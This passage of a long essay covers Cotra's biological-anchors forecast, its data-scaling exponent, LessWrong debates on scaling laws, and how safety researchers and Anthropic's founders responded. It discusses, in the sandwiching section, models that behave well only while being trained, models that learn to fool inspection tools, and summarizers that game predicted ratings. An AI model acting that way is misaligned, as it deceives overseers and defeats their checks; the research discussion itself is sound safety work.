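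Cotra used the formula to explain why AI systems in 2020 could not learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She guessed that this would take a model somewhat larger than a bee's brain, with 3 billion parameters and 10^11 operations per second, trained on samples an hour long. Training it would take about 2 × 10^25 operations and cost about $200 million. (The printed calculation puts 10^11 where the number of parameters belongs, but the result matches 3 billion.) No company had much reason to spend that much on this, so the lack of such a system was no evidence that the method would fail. She doubted the genome anchor for the same reason, since it implied a cost of only two or three million dollars.

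### How much does the exponent matter?

In the January paper, training data grows with network size N as N^0.37 under the rule for efficient training and as N^0.74 under the rule for limiting overfitting. DeepMind's 2022 revision made data grow linearly with network size.

The table shows what each exponent implies for making a network 100,000 times larger. It also shows what each implies for enlarging GPT-3, which was trained on 300 billion tokens, to Cotra's 3 × 10^14 parameters.

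| Rule | Exponent | Growth in data for a network 100,000 times larger | Tokens for an enlarged GPT-3 | Compute for an enlarged GPT-3 (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, efficient training | 0.37 | 70 times | 4.7 trillion | 8 × 10^27 |
| OpenAI, limiting overfitting | 0.74 | 5,000 times | 74 trillion | 1.3 × 10^29 |
| Cotra | 0.8 | 10,000 times | 120 trillion | 2 × 10^29 |
| Linear | 1 | 100,000 times | 510 trillion | 9 × 10^29 |

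With the smallest exponent, a brain-sized language model would need about as much compute as the lifetime anchor, which Cotra thought was the least likely of the six anchors. With the linear rule, it would need about 100 times as much.

Cotra did not discuss OpenAI's two rules where she applied the exponent, but her question fits the overfitting rule much better. Under the efficient-training rule, large networks stop training early, so the rule gives the least data that makes sense for a network of a given size. Cotra assumed that the task required a brain-sized model. If so, the model needs enough data to outperform a smaller one, and the overfitting rule estimates how that amount grows with model size. She also warned that data needs would grow faster with size if developers had to train models closer to the point where they stop improving.

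Theory suggested a still higher exponent. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* notes that data needs are known to grow linearly with parameters for the simplest, single-layer networks, and that results for several other simple cases also point to an exponent of 1. Cotra's 0.8 lies between that value and OpenAI's 0.74.

The constant K in Cotra's formula also matters. If one token counts as one sample, the formula gives 1.7 trillion tokens for a model of GPT-3's size, almost six times what OpenAI used and about half of what DeepMind would later recommend, at 20 tokens per parameter. Her forecast therefore did not follow OpenAI's advice to train large models on little text.

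### Do the laws say how much data is enough?

The most detailed argument about this step was on LessWrong, under a post in which Daniel Kokotajlo compared brains to birds and AI to aeroplanes. Inventors got aeroplanes to fly at about the time engines matched bird muscle in power for their weight, although nobody in 1900 understood how birds soar or steer. Kokotajlo argued that size and training time might matter for AI as the power-to-weight ratio did for aeroplanes, so not understanding the brain is little evidence that powerful AI is far off. He conceded that data efficiency was one of the better arguments on the other side. If AI has to learn from as little data as people do, and larger networks will not do so, matching a brain in size is not enough. He said he had based this version of the argument on Cotra's.

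Rohin Shah, the *Alignment Newsletter*'s editor, preferred Cotra's method to counting the computation in a human lifetime. The scaling laws seemed to him "quite precise and reasonably robust", whereas evolution may have built knowledge into the brain that lets people learn from little data.

Kokotajlo objected that developers can use the laws to decide how to spend a budget, but not to work out how much data a useful model needs. He suggested that a network with 10^15 parameters might need about 10^15 data points to give the best value for money, but that 10^13 parameters and 10^13 data points might already be enough for transformative work.

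Nostalgebraist replied that the January paper does answer the question, through its joint formula for size and data. The exponent of 0.74 comes from keeping the formula's two terms about equal. A network that is too large for its data does not fail. It just does little better than a smaller network would have done on the same data. OpenAI's fitted values show the pattern:

| Parameters | Tokens | Loss by the joint formula (nats) |
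|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | 10^12 | 1.46 |
| 10^15 | 10^12 | 1.35 |
| 10^12 | 10^15 | 1.37 |
| 10^15 | 10^15 | 0.82 |

Under the formula, enlarging only the network or only the dataset a thousandfold lowers the loss by 6% to 8%, while enlarging both lowers it by 44%. The loss after enlarging both is well below most estimates of the entropy of text, so the formula is unreliable at that scale. But it still shows why a brain-sized network would be wasted on a small dataset.

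Nostalgebraist had his own doubts about Cotra's use of the law. He found it more natural to choose a target loss and ask whether parameters or data would run out first. Cotra started from the number of parameters, assumed the task needed all of them, and so implicitly set the target loss at a level only a network of that size could reach.

His explanation reassured Kokotajlo, who reasoned that a brain with 10^15 synapses must be doing something that a much smaller one could not, and that a network doing the same would need about 10^15 data points. Nostalgebraist answered, to Kokotajlo's astonishment, that this one-to-one ratio came only from OpenAI's choice to count each token as a data point. If OpenAI had counted each window of about 1,000 tokens instead, the same curves would have given 10^12.

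Kokotajlo and nostalgebraist were each partly right. As nostalgebraist maintained, the joint formula gives the amount of data a network needs to reach a given loss. But nobody knew what loss a transformative model would need, or whether loss on text was the right measure, so the formula could not be used to answer Kokotajlo's question about usefulness.

Redefining a sample as 1,000 tokens instead of one makes H a thousand times larger and K a thousand times smaller, so the total stays the same. Only the product of K and H matters, and a developer can measure it only on the task in question. Cotra instead estimated K from tasks that models could already learn and combined it with horizons of up to 32 years. This calculation is weak because it assumes that a model learns no more from a year-long trial than from a single short sample.

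### Can a law for text describe a brain-sized agent?

A LessWrong commenter made the objection more generally. The commenter wrote that scaling would surely change with new kinds of data, that human brains evidently follow quite different laws from deep learning, and that a future design for general intelligence might too. The commenter therefore called GPT-3's law "a very shaky best guess".

Shah agreed that researchers had measured the laws on easy tasks and that a forecast needs some way to account for harder ones. In Cotra's model, the horizon length has to account for that difference, and Shah thought of it as a property of the task. A personal assistant would have a longer horizon than a summarizer, so it would arrive later.

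Kokotajlo read Cotra's definition as the average number of seconds per sample in training. He pointed out that a developer could keep this average short by training a model mostly on predicting the next moment and only occasionally on plans that take days. Shah accepted this. He had told Cotra that a model might learn almost everything from short-horizon prediction and then need only fine-tuning that takes little compute for the long task. That possibility was an important reason for the weight he gave to short horizons, and he believed it was for Cotra too.

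When Shah put all the weight on short horizons in his own version of the model, the median date moved about ten years earlier, to 2041. Kokotajlo's version gave 2031, although he and Shah had each changed other inputs too.

*The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* later tested the data step in reinforcement learning. Training compute still followed a power law in model size, with an exponent similar to the one for text, but the multiplier varied a great deal between environments. This supports Cotra's decision to carry the exponent over from one kind of task to another. However, researchers can predict little about a new task from the exponent alone, because the multiplier has to come from the task itself.

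Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that any law measured on current methods would still apply when it mattered. According to *Bio Anchors*, a wiki summary of Astral Codex Ten's coverage, he thought the amount of training AI really needs lies somewhere between that of evolution, which finds improvements blindly, and that of childhood, in which an intelligent mind learns as much as it can from each experience. He expected new paradigms to move AI closer to childhood. K and α would then be out of date, and Cotra's estimate of data needs would be too high.

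Cotra had deliberately estimated how much compute training would take with the methods of 2020, and accounted separately for better algorithms. The dispute was therefore over whether a steady yearly improvement could represent changes as large as Yudkowsky expected.

### Which inputs proved wrong?

By early 2026, a median in the 2050s looked much too late. Cotra had already moved her median to about 2040 in 2022. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) looks for the cause. It uses a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared Epoch AI's measurements with the inputs to a later version of the model, published by the researcher Tom Davidson in 2023.

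The forecast's largest error was in algorithmic progress. Cotra's forecast implied that better algorithms would make each unit of computation about 1.3 times as effective every year, but the measured figure was 3 times. Her estimates of spending and hardware prices were close. Her model also didn't account for developers letting their largest training runs last longer. Altogether, effective compute (raw compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the expected 3.6. At the higher rate, a ten-billion-fold increase takes just under ten years instead of 18. With the corrected numbers, Davidson's model gave a date of 2030.

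Cotra wrote that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on one study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 network halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress than this because researchers could not directly optimize for a transformative task that no model could yet do. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks, such as matching a 2012 image classifier, and hard ones.

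Kokotajlo and Shah had nearly raised this problem in their exchange. Kokotajlo calculated that, at Cotra's rate, developers would need until about 2037 to match GPT-3 with a hundredth of its compute. He asked whether Shah would bet ten to one that they would not do it by 2030. Shah declined, saying he too would rather take the other side. At the measured rate of progress, the hundredfold reduction would take a little over four years.

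Cotra gave the scaling exponent a range of values but entered algorithmic progress as a fixed number for each anchor. Marius Hobbhahn, who later founded the AI safety organization Apollo Research, criticized this choice and called the model overconfident. It gave a chance of less than 10% to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026. Epoch AI's *Direct approach* instead criticizes the model for having too many free variables and therefore producing too broad a range of training requirements.

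The retrospective also criticizes the three horizon ranges but says their errors largely cancelled out. It cites tests by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, in which models could already do tasks that take people hours. This is weaker evidence about Cotra's horizons than it seems, because METR measures how long a task takes a person, while Cotra's horizon is how much experience a model needs before one can judge a change to it. A model trained largely on short samples may still learn to do long tasks, as Kokotajlo and Shah had discussed.

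The data exponent was probably somewhat too low, though Astral Codex Ten does not list it among the mistakes. In a comment under nostalgebraist (2022), *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the researcher Jacob Hilton pointed out that DeepMind's linear rule would require ten times as much compute for a model 100,000 times larger than current ones, which by itself would delay the forecast by a few years. For Cotra's central model, 20 tokens per parameter is about nine times the data her formula gives.

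That error moved the forecast earlier, so it cannot explain why the forecast was too late. Correcting only the exponent would have made the date even later, and further from the one that now seems likely. Nobody has tested the exponent at the size where Cotra used it, because no developer has reported training a model with close to 3 × 10^14 parameters.

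## What did safety researchers conclude about their own work?

Between 2020 and 2022, AI safety researchers argued about what the scaling laws and GPT-3 meant for their plans. Some decided to work on existing language models, because dangerous systems might be larger versions of them. Some wanted access to the largest models, and some worried that publishing results like OpenAI's would speed up a race. Others saw little reason to change their work.

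### Gao's two scenarios

In *Thoughts on the Alignment Implications of Scaling Language Models* (2021), Leo Gao made the most direct argument from the scaling laws to a research agenda. He thought a model that predicted text perfectly could transform the world, and described two ways the falling loss might level off.

In the weak scenario, models learn grammar and other easy patterns first, as in Gwern's account, but never get much further. They might memorize the name of every town on Earth before getting any better at logic, and developers might run out of affordable compute before the models' logic improved. Such models would never be dangerous, so nobody would need to align them.

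In the strong scenario, the loss keeps following the curve until it reaches the entropy of text, at a cost developers can afford. Reasoning improves slowly for many orders of magnitude, then suddenly once the model has learned the easy patterns, with almost no warning from the average loss. Gao thought there was a fair chance that models only a few orders of magnitude larger would reach this point, and wanted researchers to prepare for it.

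He suggested several ways to get safe and useful work out of such a model:

- Researchers could find the model's internal understanding of human values and use it as the goal of another system. Gao gave this about a 10% chance of working.
- The model could imitate a trustworthy person, or a group of people working together.
- People could judge the model's work with the help of other models, for example by listening to two of them debate.
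- Developers could restrict the model to answering questions, perhaps only scientific ones, in the hope that it never learned enough about people to deceive them.

None of these was meant as a final solution. Gao hoped for a system safe enough to help researchers find one, and he proposed experiments they could already run on GPT-3. In the comments, Charlie Steiner asked whether people could safely search for the actions such a model rated highest. When researchers search for the image that a vision network rates most dog-like, they get a surreal mass of dogs, and a search for the highest-rated actions might go wrong in the same way.

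Gao described the post as mostly intuition, which experiments would probably prove wrong within a year.

### Cotra's case for practising on GPT-3

Three months earlier, Ajeya Cotra had reached a similar conclusion with less extrapolation. She proposed that researchers try to align "narrowly superhuman" models, meaning existing models that could outperform some group of people at a particular task. Her main example was health advice. GPT-3 was trained on a lot of medical text, but it answered questions the way a random internet user would. She wanted to know how people who knew less medicine than the model could get its best advice, and how they could tell whether they had.

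Her suggested experiment, called sandwiching, uses two groups of people, one more capable than the model and one less capable. For example, expert programmers first train a model to write code. People who can't program then try to train it to the same standard, using whatever helps, such as explanations from the model, assistance from other models, or splitting the problem into small parts. Comparing their version with the experts' version shows how close they came.

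Her closest precedent was a 2020 project that Paul Christiano led at OpenAI. People compared summaries of Reddit posts, and the researchers used these judgements to train a model that wrote better summaries than the posters' own. When they pushed the model too hard towards high predicted ratings, it produced strange, repetitive summaries.

Cotra thought researchers who practised on weak models might discover deceptive behaviour before any model could do catastrophic harm. This work would also build their practical skills and allow software engineers to join the field without a rare talent for theory.

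The scaling laws influenced this proposal only indirectly. Jared Kaplan commented on a draft, and Cotra expected larger models to create more opportunities for such work. But she argued mainly from what GPT-3 could already do, and making a model bigger did not count as progress under her rules.

She answered two main objections:

- **The work would not stop a treacherous model**, one that behaves well in training only because it knows it is being trained. Cotra agreed that her projects did not target this. She expected milder forms of treachery to appear first, and pointed out that most other alignment research did not address the problem directly either.
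- **It sounded like ordinary product development.** She replied that a company would choose easy tasks, hire the best experts and use a bigger model when results were poor. Sandwiching deliberately makes the task harder.

Eliezer Yudkowsky was more positive than Cotra had expected, but he thought the central problem was that nobody knew where GPT-3 stored its medical knowledge or how to make it use that knowledge. He had more hope for methods of looking inside the network than for better rewards from outside. His colleague Evan Hubinger called research on the inner workings of language models the most valuable direction in standard machine learning. Hubinger thought it would be too late to use tools for inspecting a model once it was actively trying to fool them, but that researchers could use them earlier to steer training away from deception. Cotra worried that a model trained this way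 might learn only to look good to the tools.

Another commenter thought any version that relied entirely on human feedback was doomed, because it would reward answers that merely looked right to the judges. Someone else questioned whether GPT-3 had usable medical knowledge at all. The model might contain a mix of true and false statements that all sounded plausible, with no way to tell them apart, in which case people would have to supply the truth.

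Sandwiching partly answers both objections, because the experts provide an independent check. That check disappears once the model is better than every expert, the situation Cotra ultimately wanted to prepare for. She hoped that methods that worked across several levels of human skill would keep working just beyond the highest.

### The move to Anthropic

Some researchers at OpenAI wanted large models for safety work before the scaling papers appeared. In 2019 Dario Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted a language model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values, so that people could train it through feedback.

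Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues. Four of its seven founders (Amodei, Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown) had worked on both of OpenAI's 2020 scaling papers. Tom Henighan, the first author of the October paper, also joined. When Anthropic (2021) announced its first funding round, of $124 million, it listed scaling laws among the team's earlier research and said it would spend the money on "computationally-intensive research".

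The fullest statement of its reasons is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). According to this document, the scaling laws convinced many of the staff that very rapid progress was likely. It gives four reasons why safety researchers need the most advanced models:

- The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level.
- Some safety methods work only with capable models.
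- Researchers need to see how their methods change as models grow.
- If large models are very dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to produce convincing evidence of it.

In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei gave an example of the second reason. He and his colleagues had written about AI debate in 2018, but models at the time could not argue coherently enough for a person to judge them.

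Anthropic overstates the scaling result when it describes scaling laws as showing that more computation brings general improvements in capabilities, since Kaplan and colleagues had measured only how well models predict text. Some of the same people were more careful in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), which contrasts the predictable loss of large models with their unpredictable specific abilities. Anthropic's strategy depends on both, because predictable loss makes a large investment less risky and unpredictable abilities mean that researchers can't simply study a small model instead.

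These reasons support giving safety researchers access to powerful models, but they don't show that a safety group has to build them. Researchers could do Cotra's projects with a model that somebody else had trained. The case for a separate company also depends on doubts about whether other developers would grant enough access or act on what safety researchers found.

Anthropic acknowledged that its research might speed up the arrival of the systems it feared. Patel asked how the company would keep up once training runs cost $10 billion. Amodei described three possibilities. Anthropic could fall behind and work with weaker models, though he doubted this would be worth much. It could stay at the frontier and accept the trade-offs. Or the risks might by then be serious enough that companies or governments would slow down, which he said Anthropic would support.

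A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum later argued that the founders had acted as "moderate accelerationists". The critic said they had sped up the development of dangerous systems, first by scaling GPT-3 and then by competing with OpenAI, and had gained only superficial safety improvements that companies would have needed anyway to satisfy customers and regulators.

### Why did they leave OpenAI?

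At the time, outsiders did not read the departures as a protest against scaling. When someone on LessWrong asked whether the news changed people's opinion of OpenAI, one commenter replied that Amodei had led the GPT-3 project and clearly had nothing against scaling.

The founders gave detailed explanations years later. In 2023 Amodei told Fortune that his group had believed two things more strongly than most people at OpenAI: that models would keep improving with more compute, almost without end, and that scaling alone would not give them the right values. In 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations event *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said OpenAI's leaders had generally accepted the scaling hypothesis but had not taken the need for care seriously enough. In another interview, reported by The Decoder, he said he left because he had lost trust in the leadership's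 sincerity, not because of a technical disagreement.

These accounts are compatible, but they make the scaling laws a poor explanation for the split. If both sides believed in scaling, the results can explain why the founders thought the stakes were high, but not why they could no longer work at OpenAI.

### Did publishing the curves speed up a race?

In August 2020, about three months after the GPT-3 paper, LessWrong users debated whether OpenAI's work was making an AI catastrophe more likely. One argument in OpenAI's favour was that spending heavily on compute now would leave less room for a sudden leap later. The person who had raised the question objected that this helps only if returns diminish before anyone reaches AGI.

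Most of the argument was about what would have happened without OpenAI. One commenter thought other companies would have built similar models within a few years, because bigger models were plainly better products. Microsoft and Nvidia had already trained large ones almost as a side project. Gwern replied that companies often ignore obvious opportunities for years, and that scaling needs fanaticism as well as resources. Gwern also argued that if AGI was only a decade or two away, a few years could determine who built it first. The commenter agreed that this mattered for who would own AGI, but doubted that alignment researchers would gain much from a two-year delay.

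Another participant, Vaniver, thought the question was almost too hard to answer in public, because the people who knew most about OpenAI had the most reason to be discreet and critics would find it awkward to name individual researchers whose work they considered harmful. Vaniver suggested looking at whom OpenAI hired and how working there changed them. Someone else worried that GPT-3 was so impressive that it would attract students to building more powerful models without much thought for safety.

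Gao had wondered whether discussing the implications of scaling laws was hazardous, but by June 2021 he had decided that the "ship sailed the moment the GPT-3 paper went live". Developers in several countries were already competing on parameter counts, and he did not think his post would add noticeably to their enthusiasm.

Cotra considered the same risk for her own proposal. The world was spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI, roughly a hundred times what she expected to go into the kind of work she proposed. So each dollar spent on her projects would have to attract about $100 of other investment to speed up AI by the same proportion as it increased safety work. She thought this unlikely, but conceded that an exciting demonstration would attract more money than a written argument, which made her somewhat less keen on the idea.

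Historical evidence suggests that demonstrations did matter more than scaling curves. According to Hao's later reporting, DeepMind put more resources into language models because of GPT-3, but Google, Meta and the large Chinese companies fully committed only after ChatGPT. Hao also describes a memo in favour of scaling language models that the researcher Geoffrey Irving took from OpenAI to DeepMind in 2019, before the scaling laws paper came out in January 2020. Keeping the paper secret would not have stopped researchers from taking ideas to other companies.

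The curves still had some effect. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) calls scaling-law results a major driver of the surge in research and investment, but it cites the January paper together with the GPT-3 paper and DeepMind's 2022 revision, so this is not evidence about the January paper alone. By 2023 Anthropic generally did not publish research that made models more capable, to avoid speeding up progress. Its founders had thus become more cautious about publishing than they were at OpenAI.

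### Reasons for changing little

Many theorists were looking for an alignment method that would work even under the worst assumptions about how a model generalizes, and a smoother or steeper loss curve did not make that problem easier. Christiano thought Cotra's proposal was among the best kinds of alignment research for large numbers of people to do, but considered his own theoretical work a better use of his time. Rohin Shah also called the proposal a strong baseline but thought his conceptual work was more important. Still, he was developing a related benchmark and thought he might join a project like Cotra's within two years.

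Some researchers expected advanced AI to come from something other than larger language models. Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain learns, suspected in 2020 that Transformers lacked some kinds of computation that general intelligence needs. Gao took this possibility seriously, but thought that people who predict a permanent limit to neural networks are usually wrong. Even Amodei told Patel that after GPT-3 he had wondered whether adding reinforcement learning would be more efficient than continuing to enlarge the models.

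Another reason was that nobody can tell from a falling loss what a system will try to do. A defender of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote that its researchers had always expected models to learn which answers people call ethical, and that they thought the hard part was getting a system to act on those answers. Amodei similarly told Patel that a model learns facts by predicting text, but that the text does not determine what the model should value. Ethan Caballero, whose lectures covered the scaling laws, told The Inside View that abilities tend to improve steadily with scale, while properties such as controllability might not.

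This objection is sound, and it counts against the hope that scaling would solve alignment by itself. Gao and Cotra both assumed that capable models would not automatically be safe, so their proposals are unaffected.

### Amodei and Cotra in 2025 and 2026

Amodei still defends the inference from scaling. In 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations that the trends his team had measured on models costing $1,000 to $10,000 had continued as costs rose towards billions. He was 70% to 80% confident that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields within about two to four years. In 2026 he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he held the same hypothesis as in 2017, when he wrote "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". If he remembers correctly, the 2020 papers confirmed a belief he already had. He also has a large stake in the hypothesis because his company depends on it being right.

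Access to the largest models is still one argument for working at Anthropic. *The Checklist*, by a safety researcher there, says the team's ability to do safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology, and treats a failed training run or a shortage of compute as a threat to that work.

Cotra has kept her interest in practical work but broadened her aims. In 2022 she warned that training powerful models with simple forms of human feedback would probably lead to an AI takeover, yet she remained fairly optimistic about sandwiching. She had joined the evaluation group METR by the time 80,000 Hours published *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan is ‘use AI to make AI safe’*, an interview recorded in October 2025. According to its summary, she now wants better early warnings, more openness from AI companies, and a plan for using AI labour on the problems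 that AI creates. The plan develops her 2021 argument that well-aligned assistants could help people through the arrival of more powerful systems.

Researchers still disagree about whether smooth progress makes that plan safe. One optimistic argument is that each generation of models can help align the next, because the step between them is small. A researcher who had overseen models at an AI company replied that progress is smooth but exponential, so each step is larger than the one before. The company also still relied heavily on people to catch alignment problems.
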